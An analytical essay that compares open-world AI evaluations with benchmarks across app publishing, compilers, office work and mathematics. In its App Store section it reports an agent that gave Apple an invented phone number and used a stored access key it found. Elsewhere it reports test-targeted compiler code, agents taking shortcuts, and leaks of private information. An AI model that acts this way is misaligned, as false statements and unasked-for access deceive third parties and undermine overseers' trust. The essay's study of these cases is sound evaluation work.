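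Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, turned the idea into a rule he calls verifier's law. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he proposes that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to check. He lists five properties that make a task suitable for training, and notes that almost all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four. The table applies his list to a coding benchmark and to the App Store.

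| Property | Fixing a bug in SWE-bench | Getting an app into the App Store |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what counts as success | Yes, the hidden tests pass | Yes, the app is in the store |
| Checking is fast | Yes, a program runs the tests | No, Apple took ten days in the CRUX experiment |
| Evaluators can check many attempts at once | Yes | No, every attempt needs Apple's reviewers |
| The check closely follows quality | Mostly, though some tests were faulty | Poorly, since Apple approved an app with a broken switch |
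| Attempts can be ranked from worse to better | Only by averaging over many tasks | Hardly, since Apple approves or rejects |

If Wei is right, developers should be able to train models to fix bugs long before they can train them to publish apps. Models were solving about three quarters of SWE-bench Verified by the summer of 2025, and the CRUX agent got its app published in early 2026, which fits that order. But these are different abilities, and nobody seems to have tried the App Store task with the 2025 models, so the order may only reflect when someone thought of running the experiment.

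A high benchmark score may not show the ability at all, which weakens the argument that benchmarks reveal capabilities first. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published at the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks. He argued that development teams build training tasks very close to the ones in the benchmarks, so a model can improve in that small area without becoming more capable in general. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of multiple-choice medical questions. A model that always guesses when it is unsure will score higher, but the same habit makes it worse at helping with clinical decisions. In cases like this, the benchmark gives the earlier signal, but it wrongly indicates that the model has the ability.

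A defender of benchmarks could reply that real-world success often follows success on a benchmark. If it usually came a year later, people could use the benchmark score as a forecast, however artificial the tasks were. They would need to know the usual delay in each field and how often real-world success never comes. In AI research, it hadn't come by the time of CRUX's second experiment. Agents were by then making progress on research tasks that a program could grade, but the experts rejected both papers.

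The two arguments are partly compatible, because benchmarks can err in both directions. A benchmark signals a capability late when a low budget or an obstacle like a CAPTCHA lowers the score, and early when training on similar tasks inflates it. Which kind of test gives the first signal therefore depends on which error is larger in a given field, and neither argument establishes that in advance.

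### The App Store experiment

CRUX chose app publishing for its first experiment because researchers had already tested coding thoroughly. They knew much less about whether agents could handle the bureaucracy of releasing software, such as obtaining certificates, writing a privacy policy and answering a company's questionnaires. The team therefore asked for a simple app and defined success as getting it into the store. It also counted how often a person had to step in.

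The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw. It had almost full control of a virtual Mac, plus accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The team told it that it was being evaluated and would lose marks for avoidable requests for help, but could freely hand over tasks such as CAPTCHAs. Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI models increasingly recognise tests anyway, and that an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can publish one, whether or not it knows it is being tested.

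The team first did two dry runs, stopping before submission to avoid wasting Apple's reviewers' time, and fixed several faults these exposed in the set-up. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

During those ten days, the agent checked every five minutes whether Apple had answered. These checks cost about $975, compared with $25 for building and submitting the app. The agent made them cheaper by giving them to helper agents and keeping shorter notes. If it cost $35 an hour to run before this change and $3 an hour afterwards, it must have made the change after only about eight hours, since ten days at the higher rate would have cost $8,400. OpenClaw normally wakes an agent every 30 minutes. At that interval and the lower cost per check, the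 wait would have cost about $120, and a person checking once a day would have paid almost nothing.

In one of the five interventions, someone restarted OpenClaw after it crashed. Apple's rules required a person to approve the release, and people also had to handle Apple's security dialogs, such as those for two-factor authentication, because they are designed to ignore clicks from software. Only one intervention was the agent's fault. While waiting for Apple, it could no longer find the login details it had been given and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the earlier details. The agent then found a stored access key in a hidden folder and went back to checking without logging in again.

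The agent made another mistake when Apple's form asked for a phone number. It had asked for help with the login, but this time it invented an answer, using a number reserved for fiction. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team discovered the fake number only when it went through the logs. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that telling the agent about the evaluation may have contributed, because it gave the agent a reason to avoid asking questions. A test that recorded only the outcome would have missed both the mistake and the agent's willingness to give a company false information to get through a form.

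Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment didn't show how the agent would have dealt with a rejection. That could be a serious gap for a developer with one app, but a spammer with hundreds of apps could just drop the rejected ones.

The four other interventions were incidental to whether an agent can find its way through Apple's process, where a dialog that doesn't respond to the agent's clicks is just a nuisance. But that dialog is one of the main obstacles for spammers who want to flood the store without employing anyone. It probably wouldn't delay them for long, since a person who spent five minutes on each app could get nearly 100 apps through in an eight-hour day.

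The team published the result, with its warning about automated spam, in mid-April 2026, four weeks after telling Apple's product security staff.

### What happened in the App Store afterwards

The number of apps did rise. Earlier in 2026, The Information had reported an 84% surge in new apps, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines against apps that ‘do not add value’*. At Apple's developer conference in June, its chief executive, Tim Cook, said that developers were submitting well over 1,000 apps an hour. By July, submissions had doubled that year while downloads had not kept up, as reported by Mehrotra (2026), in *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple’s App Store, and users are getting sick*. ("Vibecoded" apps are ones that people make by describing to an AI what they want.)

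The various counts don't measure the same thing. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower, which show submissions rising steadily for several years from a low of around 420,000. Apple gave a figure of more than 200,000 a week, or over 10 million a year, which presumably includes updates to existing apps. Even 5,000 extra submissions a week from agents would increase Apple's total by only 2.5%.

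It is less clear whether reviews slowed down. Apple denied The Information's report and said it processed 90% of submissions within 48 hours, with an average of 1.5 days. If so, the CRUX app's ten-day wait was unusually long. In October, several game developers told Mobilegamer.biz that approvals took up to several weeks, and its article *App Store review times are being dragged down by a flood* (2026) blames AI-made apps. These developers were anonymous and had contacted the site themselves, so they may not be typical. Apple's figures are also several months older than their complaints, so both accounts could be accurate. The developers did not have this trouble with Google's store, so the delays may stem as much from how Apple reviews apps as from how many it receives.

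Apple tightened its rule against spam on 8 June, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Updates App Store Rules to Remove Copycat Apps*, about twelve weeks after the CRUX team's notice. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) gives the old and new versions. Apple already rejected most new apps in crowded categories such as flashlights and fortune telling, and could expel spammers. It now also tells developers not to submit apps that are "indistinguishable from what's already widely available," and it may remove existing apps in crowded categories if nobody updates or wants them. Breathing exercises aren't on the list of crowded categories, but simple timers are, and a reviewer could well decide the CRUX app was too much like others in the store.

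The experiment probably wasn't the main reason for the change. The new wording is about low quality and imitation, and applies equally to people and agents. Apple had already introduced a rule against copycat apps in November 2025, about four months before it heard from the CRUX team, as 9to5Mac notes. Its efforts against mass-produced apps go back to at least 2017, when *Apple Is Quietly Scrubbing the App Store* (Reisinger, 2017) described a ban on apps made with commercial templates or app-generation services.

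The warning has partly come true, since there are more low-effort apps and Apple has had to respond. But the increase began before the experiment. Kapoor and colleagues themselves cite a December 2025 report that the App Store had just had its biggest year for releases in nearly a decade. They also warned specifically about agents that submit apps on their own. The published figures don't separate those apps from ones that people made with AI and submitted themselves, so it isn't known whether agents now submit apps in large numbers.

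The experiment gives even less support to the claim that open-world evaluations reveal capabilities before benchmarks do, because no benchmark of app publishing existed for comparison. The nearest comparison may be MacAgentBench, but it tests other tasks. Yutori lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 39.2% on it in the basic scaffold, which is not the one CRUX used. Someone who saw only that score might have doubted that the model could get an app published, but these differences make the comparison weak. It is also unclear when agents first became able to publish an app. The team tested one model once, so the result shows that agents could do it by March 2026, but an older model might have managed it months earlier.

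The experiment cheaply tested an ability that benchmarks had left out, in enough detail to be useful to Apple. The logs show that the agent got past forms, certificates and a privacy policy, but security dialogs stopped it. If Apple wants to make automated submissions harder, it could require a person to respond to a similar dialog for every app.

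## Evidence from software and office work

The App Store experiment had no matching benchmark, but in software and office work, people have run both open-ended evaluations and standard benchmarks on the same models, sometimes on nearly the same job.

### A compiler and a browser

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes using his C compiler project to test the whole series of Claude 4 models. He says he wanted to find what models could "just barely achieve" so that people could prepare for what later models would do reliably. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 wrote one that could build the Linux kernel for three processor families, as well as the databases SQLite and Postgres and the video game Doom.

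Carlini repeated the job, so his results can be compared with the SWE-bench Verified scores that Anthropic published for the same models and with METR's estimates of those models' time horizons.

| Model | Release | SWE-bench Verified | 50% time horizon | C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | May and August 2025 | 72.5% and 74.5% | 1–2 hours | Barely works |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 80.9% | About 5 hours | Passes large test suites |
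| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 80.8% | About 12 hours | Builds Linux |

SWE-bench Verified was saturated and showed no progress between the last two models. The time horizon more than doubled, although the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. Willison (2026) notes in *The Claude C Compiler* that Carlini's post appeared on 5 February. METR's estimate followed later that month, but Carlini works at Anthropic and could use Opus 4.6 before its release, so the gap of a few weeks reflects who had access to the model. The compiler and the time horizon both showed progress with the same model.

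Still, the compiler showed that agents could finish a project that might take an expert months, which few readers would have guessed from a time horizon of 12 hours. Sixteen agents worked on it in parallel for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions, with good tests to catch their mistakes. Models get much less time, parallel work and test feedback on METR's tasks.

It is harder to say how much of the success belongs to the agents. Kapoor and colleagues list the human role in this project as monitoring, which seems too modest. Carlini put most of his effort into building tests and feedback for the agents. When the 16 agents started on the Linux kernel, they all kept hitting the same bug, fixing it and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini then had the standard GCC compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handle the rest. If the kernel broke, the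 fault lay in the agents' share of the files, so each agent could look for a different bug. This was a clever idea from an expert, and a very different kind of help from restarting a crashed program. If the earlier models didn't have equally good tests, part of the improvement between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may come from the scaffold.

The compiler also had serious gaps. It relied on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32. Toward the end of the project, new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked. Kapoor and colleagues note that the first complaint in the project's public issue tracker was that the compiler failed on "hello world", the first program in most programming textbooks.

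Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He calls it real progress and a "competent textbook implementation", the kind of thing a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. He found design choices that seemed intended to pass the tests, and he doubts that the compiler will work well on programs outside them. He also thinks that the model in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC, which it had seen in training. He doesn't object to this, since he learned from GCC himself when he built a compiler. But contamination can therefore affect an open-world evaluation as well as a benchmark, even when, as here, the agents have no internet access. The result is good evidence that agents can build a large program of a well-documented kind, but much weaker evidence that they can build one of an unfamiliar kind.

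Three weeks before Carlini's post, the coding company Cursor announced a similar project. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes how hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. In the first version of the scaffold, the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. Twenty of them did about as much work as two or three, and they avoided the hard problems. The agents made progress once Lin's team split them into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out.

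Two days after the announcement, a critic tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. The critic also checked the last 100 saved versions of the code and found none that compiled cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). Three days later, after Cursor had repaired the code and added instructions, the programmer Simon Willison got the browser running. Google's home page and his own site were legible and looked mostly correct, with some obvious glitches (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Anyone using public builds to date the first working browser would therefore have changed their answer within a week, even though the model had not changed.

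Lin later explained the errors to Willison (2026) in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. His team let agents save code with small mistakes because making every version compile would have held up other agents, and agents usually fixed the mistakes a few versions later. He also said one agent had switched off JavaScript, which most modern websites need, because the agents hadn't finished that part of the browser. The agents used an existing library for some of the page layout, although the browser was supposed to be written from scratch.

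Other engineers' verdicts were mixed. Oliver Medhurst, who used to work at Mozilla, told The Register it was impressive that the browser worked at all, but called it badly bloated and "definitely not a good browser engine" (*Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*). Jonas Nelle, a Cursor engineer, told Goldman (2026) that he wouldn't delete Chrome for it, but that no earlier model could have done as well (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

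The cost of the browser is very unclear. Kapoor and colleagues put it at about 3 billion tokens and $10,000 to $50,000, while Lin writes of trillions of tokens. A status screen in Willison's interview, from a later run on one machine, appears to show 12.9 billion input tokens after 46 hours of work on page styling alone. So Lin's figure looks more plausible, and the real cost may have been far above $50,000. A browser that costs millions of dollars in computing is a much less urgent warning of cheap software than one that costs $20,000.

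The benchmarks of the time did little to predict how models would behave on such a long job. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored within about a point of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but Lin found that GPT-5.2 kept working while Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. This is one team's impression in one scaffold, though a test of short tasks would miss this sort of difference.

These projects surprised people who followed the field closely, which is perhaps the best evidence that they revealed something new. Earlier that January, Willison had predicted that somebody would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029. He wrote that Cursor's result was about the quality he had in mind, and that he might have been off by three years. Carlini, who works at an AI company, hadn't expected his compiler to be anywhere near possible so early in 2026. Both men knew the benchmark scores.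 But two experts are a small sample, and people whose expectations came true have less reason to write about it.

### MirrorCode

Compilers and browsers suit agents unusually well because both have detailed public specifications and thousands of existing tests. The specifications and tests also make this kind of work fairly easy to turn into a benchmark, as Epoch AI and METR did with MirrorCode. They published preliminary results in April 2026 and, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), launched the full benchmark in June.

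A model has to rebuild a program without seeing its code, but it may run the original and read its documentation and some example tests. Epoch AI checks the result with hundreds to thousands of tests per program, and keeps about a third of them hidden so that a model can't pass by memorising answers. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. The 25 target programs include command-line utilities, interpreters and tools for compression and cryptography.

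Claude Opus 4.7 led at the launch with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. In its best-known result, it rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Rein and his co-developers think an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. They add in a footnote that the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure under the benchmark's strict rule. They treat this as near-perfect, which seems fair.

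Opus 4.6, the model behind Carlini's compiler, also rebuilt gotree in MirrorCode's preliminary results, so the compiler's two-month lead disappears if each result is dated by the model that produced it. The comparison is less favorable to open-world evaluation when older models are included. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' finding that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, though they could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. If MirrorCode had existed in mid-2025, it would have shown agents rebuilding small programs more than six months before the compiler appeared, and its score would have risen steadily since.

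A 30% score on small programs might not have alarmed anyone, though, because people would have had to trust the trend, which is much harder to grasp than a compiler that builds Linux.

Models have probably seen the original programs in training, as they had seen GCC. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they apparently had memorised. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the results, though it may have helped. Epoch AI has since dropped the smallest programs from its leaderboard and changed the budgets, so the 56% isn't comparable with current scores. Epoch AI still describes MirrorCode as not fully solved.

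### Passing the tests and passing review

In everyday programming, benchmarks indicated an ability well before work on real projects confirmed it. In METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on about 38% of the tasks, but METR judged that none of it could be merged into the projects' main code without changes. The usual problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. Even the solutions that passed every test would have taken a person nearly half an hour to fix.

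*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the benchmark's tests. When they reviewed human fixes that their projects had already accepted, without knowing which these were, they approved only 68%. Adjusted for this, their approval rate for AI code was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

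That gap implies a rough lead time. If it applied to Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9% in November 2025, maintainers would have approved about 57% of its work. Test scores had already passed 57% by February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3%. On these figures, SWE-bench scores reached that level about nine months before maintainer approval did. The delay would probably be shorter in practice, because the agents had only one try. Like human programmers, they could fix a change after a bad review and submit it again.

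*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR's best-known study of real use, measured whether AI saves programmers time. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for years, and randomly chose whether to allow AI on each of the 246 tasks the developers listed. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. Many of them were using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that had scored 62.3%.

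In February 2026, METR reported on a second round, which had started in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Better models would be expected to shift the results in this direction, but both intervals include no effect. METR also found that 30% to 50% of developers had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true saving is likely to be larger, and METR decided to redesign the experiment.

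The trial is only loosely comparable with SWE-bench because it measured how fast people work with AI. An agent that can fix a bug alone may still slow down an expert who has to check its work. Still, the SWE-bench scores of early 2025 did not mean that AI was already speeding up experienced programmers, at least on code they knew well.

### A simulated shop and a real one

The benchmark and real-world tests of shopkeeping are unusually well matched, because Andon Labs was involved in both. In February 2025 its researchers published *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. Even the best models had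 runs that failed, often after the agent misread a delivery date and never recovered.

In June 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs reported on the first phase of Project Vend, their real shop. The shop was run by a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and lost money. So the benchmark gave the first positive signal, about four months before the shop's negative result. Simulated customers only choose whether to buy, but the real customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed talking the agent into discounts.

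Anthropic described the profitable second phase in December 2025, ten months after Vending-Bench. The new phase had better tools as well as newer models, so the improvement isn't all due to the models. Kapoor and colleagues recount that *Wall Street Journal* reporters, whom Anthropic had invited to attack a version of the system, still manipulated the agent into giving away its stock. An agent that makes a profit among mostly friendly colleagues may not stay profitable among strangers who know its weaknesses.

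In the third phase, Andon Labs has given a Claude agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, where it has to hire staff and design the brand as well as make a profit. If Luna succeeds, the shop will have revealed the capability before any benchmark, but only because no benchmark covers a job like that.

AI Village has no such counterpart. Since April 2025, the group AI Digest has given several agents their own computers and a shared chat, and set them goals such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 a year. The agents invented facts, got stuck in loops and struggled with basic clicking, and at one point they tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Models from late 2025 did noticeably better. But the goals keep changing, so it is hard to tell when the agents gained a particular ability, and harder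 still to tell whether a benchmark had already shown it.

### Office work

OpenAI's GDPval seemed to show AI close to professional standard by the autumn of 2025. Experts compared work by AI with work by professionals in 44 occupations, without knowing which was which. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in September, the experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of cases. In December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

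Two months later, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tested agents on his own job. For *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Ho, 2026), he gave Claude Code and ChatGPT Atlas, an OpenAI browser with a built-in agent, three tasks that Epoch had needed done: reproducing an interactive web page for an economic model with 40 parameters, writing an article in Epoch's style about AI progress in 2025, and moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The agents partly succeeded at reproducing the web page and moving the article, but they made up data and failed at basic operations on the screen. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents could handle jobs 40 to 100 times longer when they worked through text than when they had to look at a screen and click.

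Moving an article is by far the easiest of the three tasks for a person. GDPval doesn't test chores like this, because it supplies the files and asks for a finished document. Its high scores were probably a fair measure of how well models produced documents, but a poor guide to whether an agent could do a person's full day of work.

In October 2025, at almost the same time as GDPval, CAIS and Scale AI published the *Remote Labor Index*, which gave the opposite impression. It consisted of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as video, architecture and game design, and the best agent produced work that a client would accept on 2.5% of them. The projects had taken people about 29 hours on average, compared with about seven for GDPval's tasks, and many needed software for drawing or editing video. The best scores were therefore near the middle of the scale on GDPval and near the bottom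 on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval could be cited as evidence that benchmarks were ahead of real office work, and the Remote Labor Index as evidence of the reverse. Ho's tasks, a few months later, were more consistent with the Remote Labor Index.

Epoch AI has since repeated the exercise with much stronger models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six topped Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Models therefore still perform better on benchmarks than in real office work, at least by the standard of one demanding employer.

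### Realistic tasks as benchmarks

Several groups have tried to build benchmarks from cluttered, ordinary office and household work. The most detailed recent attempt is *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), from the foundation behind OpenClaw and several partners. *ShellBench* derives 100 everyday tasks from more than 10 million of people's requests to AI assistants. An agent gets a short request and a folder with a median of 188 files, some of them out of date or contradictory, and some containing phishing emails. For 90 of the tasks, a language model checks the result against a list of criteria, and the agent has to meet all of them.

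The team tested 19 models in five scaffolds in November and early December 2026, with 84,600 attempts in all. GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.5%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Among the top five models, changing the scaffold typically moved the score by 9.6 points, slightly more than changing the model did.

Each agent tried every task three times at each effort setting, which gives an unusually good view of reliability. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in 75.1% of these groups of three attempts, and all three times in 48.8%. If its chance of success had been 62.5% on every task, it would have succeeded at least once about 95% of the time, and all three times only about 24% of the time. Its failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and its results varied between attempts in only about a quarter of the groups.

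However, the score depends heavily on the criteria. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant that suited a whole group, when one restaurant was closed for a private event and another had two branches that were easy to confuse. Agents chose the right place in 828 of 846 attempts (98%) but passed in only 220 (26%). In 518 attempts, their only fault was that they hadn't named all the files behind the decision. A person reading the logs of one of those attempts would see both the correct choice and the incomplete list of files, while the pass rate counts the attempt only as a failure.

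Another weak point is the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which also came third in the ranking. Koc and colleagues had people check 290 of its decisions and got a clear verdict on 278. People disagreed with 12 of its 198 passes and 16 of its 80 fails. That is decent accuracy on a single criterion, but a typical task has seven or eight. If the judge's mistakes are independent, more than a third of the tasks it passes could contain a criterion that a person would have failed. No one checked whole tasks by hand, so the actual figure may be quite different.

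Scores on realistic benchmarks also don't transfer well from one to another. APEX-Agents tests agents on banking, law and consulting tasks that take people several hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads its leaderboard on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 75.5%. On ShellBench, the same model scores 48.9% at its highest effort setting, behind at least six others. Professional work isn't obviously easier than the everyday errands in ShellBench, so the difference may come from the grading, the files or the scaffold. Either score alone would be a misleading measure of the model's readiness for office work.

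ShellBench can't yet show which kind of test reveals capabilities first, because all the models tested on it date from roughly the same period. Running it on models from 2025 would show when scores began to rise, as the MirrorCode team's comparison with older models did for MirrorCode. This would be cheap for models priced similarly to GPT-6.1 Sol, which costs an estimated $0.19 per attempt, or about $19 for one pass through all 100 tasks.

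The benchmark does capture some of what evaluators otherwise find only by reading logs. Agents got everything factually right in 40,871 attempts, but in 11.2% of those they broke a safety criterion, for example by revealing private information in an email. A benchmark can catch such behaviour thousands of times, but only if somebody thought of it when writing the criteria. Criteria are unlikely to cover something like the false phone number in the App Store experiment.

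## Evidence from mathematics and AI research

Unsolved problems in mathematics are hard tasks that nobody wrote as a test. AI systems had solved a few obscure ones by early 2026 and a famous one that May. Over the same period, Epoch AI tested leading models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. Mathematics is therefore one of the few fields where both real-world and benchmark results have fairly clear dates.

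### Unsolved problems as a test

Unsolved mathematics problems have two advantages that few tests combine. They have no known answer that could have leaked into a model's training data, and other people can check a proposed proof. If the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check it.

Sometimes, though, people call a problem open because they don't know that an answer exists. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, as Doocs recounts. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Similarly, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, but it seems to have skipped much of the intended work by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had never seen, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

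Each problem also works as a test only once, because later models may have read the solution. Researchers can still compare models by having them all try a problem before anyone publishes the answer. The First Proof project, which began in February 2026, does this with questions from mathematicians' own research whose answers they have found but not yet published.

When an AI solves an open problem, the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort people had already put into it. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has catalogued 1,217 Erdős problems, of which 652 were still unsolved in September 2026, and many of them had never attracted much attention. An AI's failure to solve an open problem is even less informative, since the problem may be too hard for anyone.

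Unsolved mathematical problems are only partly open-world evaluations. They are long and nobody knows the answer, but they involve no forms, customers or broken websites, and people judge the proof rather than the logs. Because proofs are easy to check, mathematics meets most of Jason Wei's conditions for fields where AI should improve quickly. Comparing these problems with benchmarks therefore shows whether new discoveries come before benchmark scores, but not whether success at messy work does.

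### FrontierMath scores and open problems by date

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, originally had 50 research-level problems. Answers are usually numbers or formulas, which a program checks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that a typical problem on the benchmark takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20, although the difference could be due to chance.

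QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best Tier 4 score was about 5% at launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The table lists scores from that period alongside results on open problems.

| Date | A Tier 4 score from about that time | Result on open problems | Was the model public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | Ten "unsolved" Erdős problems, already solved in the literature | Yes |
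| Early 2026 | 19% (Gemini 3 Pro) | Several Erdős problems of unclear importance | Often unclear |
| May 2026 | 48% (Google's AI co-mathematician) | Unit distance conjecture | No |
| July 2026 | 88% on the corrected version (Claude Fable 5) | Jacobian conjecture | Yes |
| September 2026 | 97.6% on the corrected version (GPT-6 Astra) | Ten major problems | Not when it solved them |

The scores aren't strictly comparable. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit for each attempt tenfold, to one million, because models kept running out. Google's system also gained a lot from its scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 19% without it, according to AgentWiki.

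The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Since 1946, most mathematicians had believed that a kind of square grid was essentially the best arrangement. OpenAI announced that an internal model had found an infinite family of better arrangements, with an advantage that grows like a fixed power of *n*. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* dates the announcement to 20 May 2026 and notes that the public couldn't use the model.

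FrontierMath understated what models could do at the time. Nine days before the announcement, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a corrected version that fixed errors in 42% of the problems, and all scores rose. If Tier 4 had errors at the same rate and no model could get credit for a faulty problem, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 58% on the old version. Google's 48% was therefore probably much closer to the maximum than it looked.

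So the open problem gave the clearer public signal, but only about three weeks before the corrected benchmark did. Even that lead comes from comparing an unreleased model with released ones. OpenAI had many of the FrontierMath problems and could have tested its internal model on them first. If it did, its staff would have seen the benchmark results before anyone else saw either signal.

The benchmark result came first for the Jacobian conjecture. If a polynomial map from a space to itself has a Jacobian determinant that is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be reversed near every point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map could then reverse it everywhere. Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample on 20 July, crediting Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified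 the counterexample with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Claude Fable 5, a public model, had scored 88% on Tier 4 more than five weeks before the announcement.

GPT-6 Astra's results on open problems again came before its benchmark score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a Tier 4 score of 98%, rounded, and says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Before the model was released, the blogger thezvi discussed those results in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Fable 5 had already scored 88% by then, so the benchmark had little room to show further improvement, and the ten solutions showed progress that a gain of about 10 points could not.

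People who followed the benchmark got a warning at least three months before the unit distance result. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* described how quickly models had gone from struggling with high-school mathematics to solving problems meant for top experts. It predicted that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved, and cited the first Erdős solutions as early signs. It didn't predict which problem AI would solve or how important that problem would be. A result on a famous conjecture was also probably much more persuasive than a rising benchmark score.

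Mathematicians soon began using AI widely. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25% did in August, with 6% crediting it with a substantial contribution to the research. If wide use began in August, mathematicians had about three months' notice from the unit distance result and at least six from Epoch's forecast.

### The same models on 68 open problems

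A famous solution shows that AI can solve such a problem, but not how often. To measure this, Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose unsolved Erdős problems that he thought were important and difficult, and he picked 68. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each given one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, solved none.

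GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest problems with known answers and 3% on important problems with no known answer. Fable 5 scored 88% and 0%, even though a Fable model had contributed to one of the year's most famous results. Someone who extrapolated from the Jacobian counterexample to open problems in general would have greatly overestimated how many these models could solve.

The 3% is partly a result of the rules. A model had to write its proof in Lean, which can take far more work than finding the proof. The unit distance proof was 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. The budget also mattered. GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems in further attempts with more money and different scaffolds, and each solution cost more than $300.

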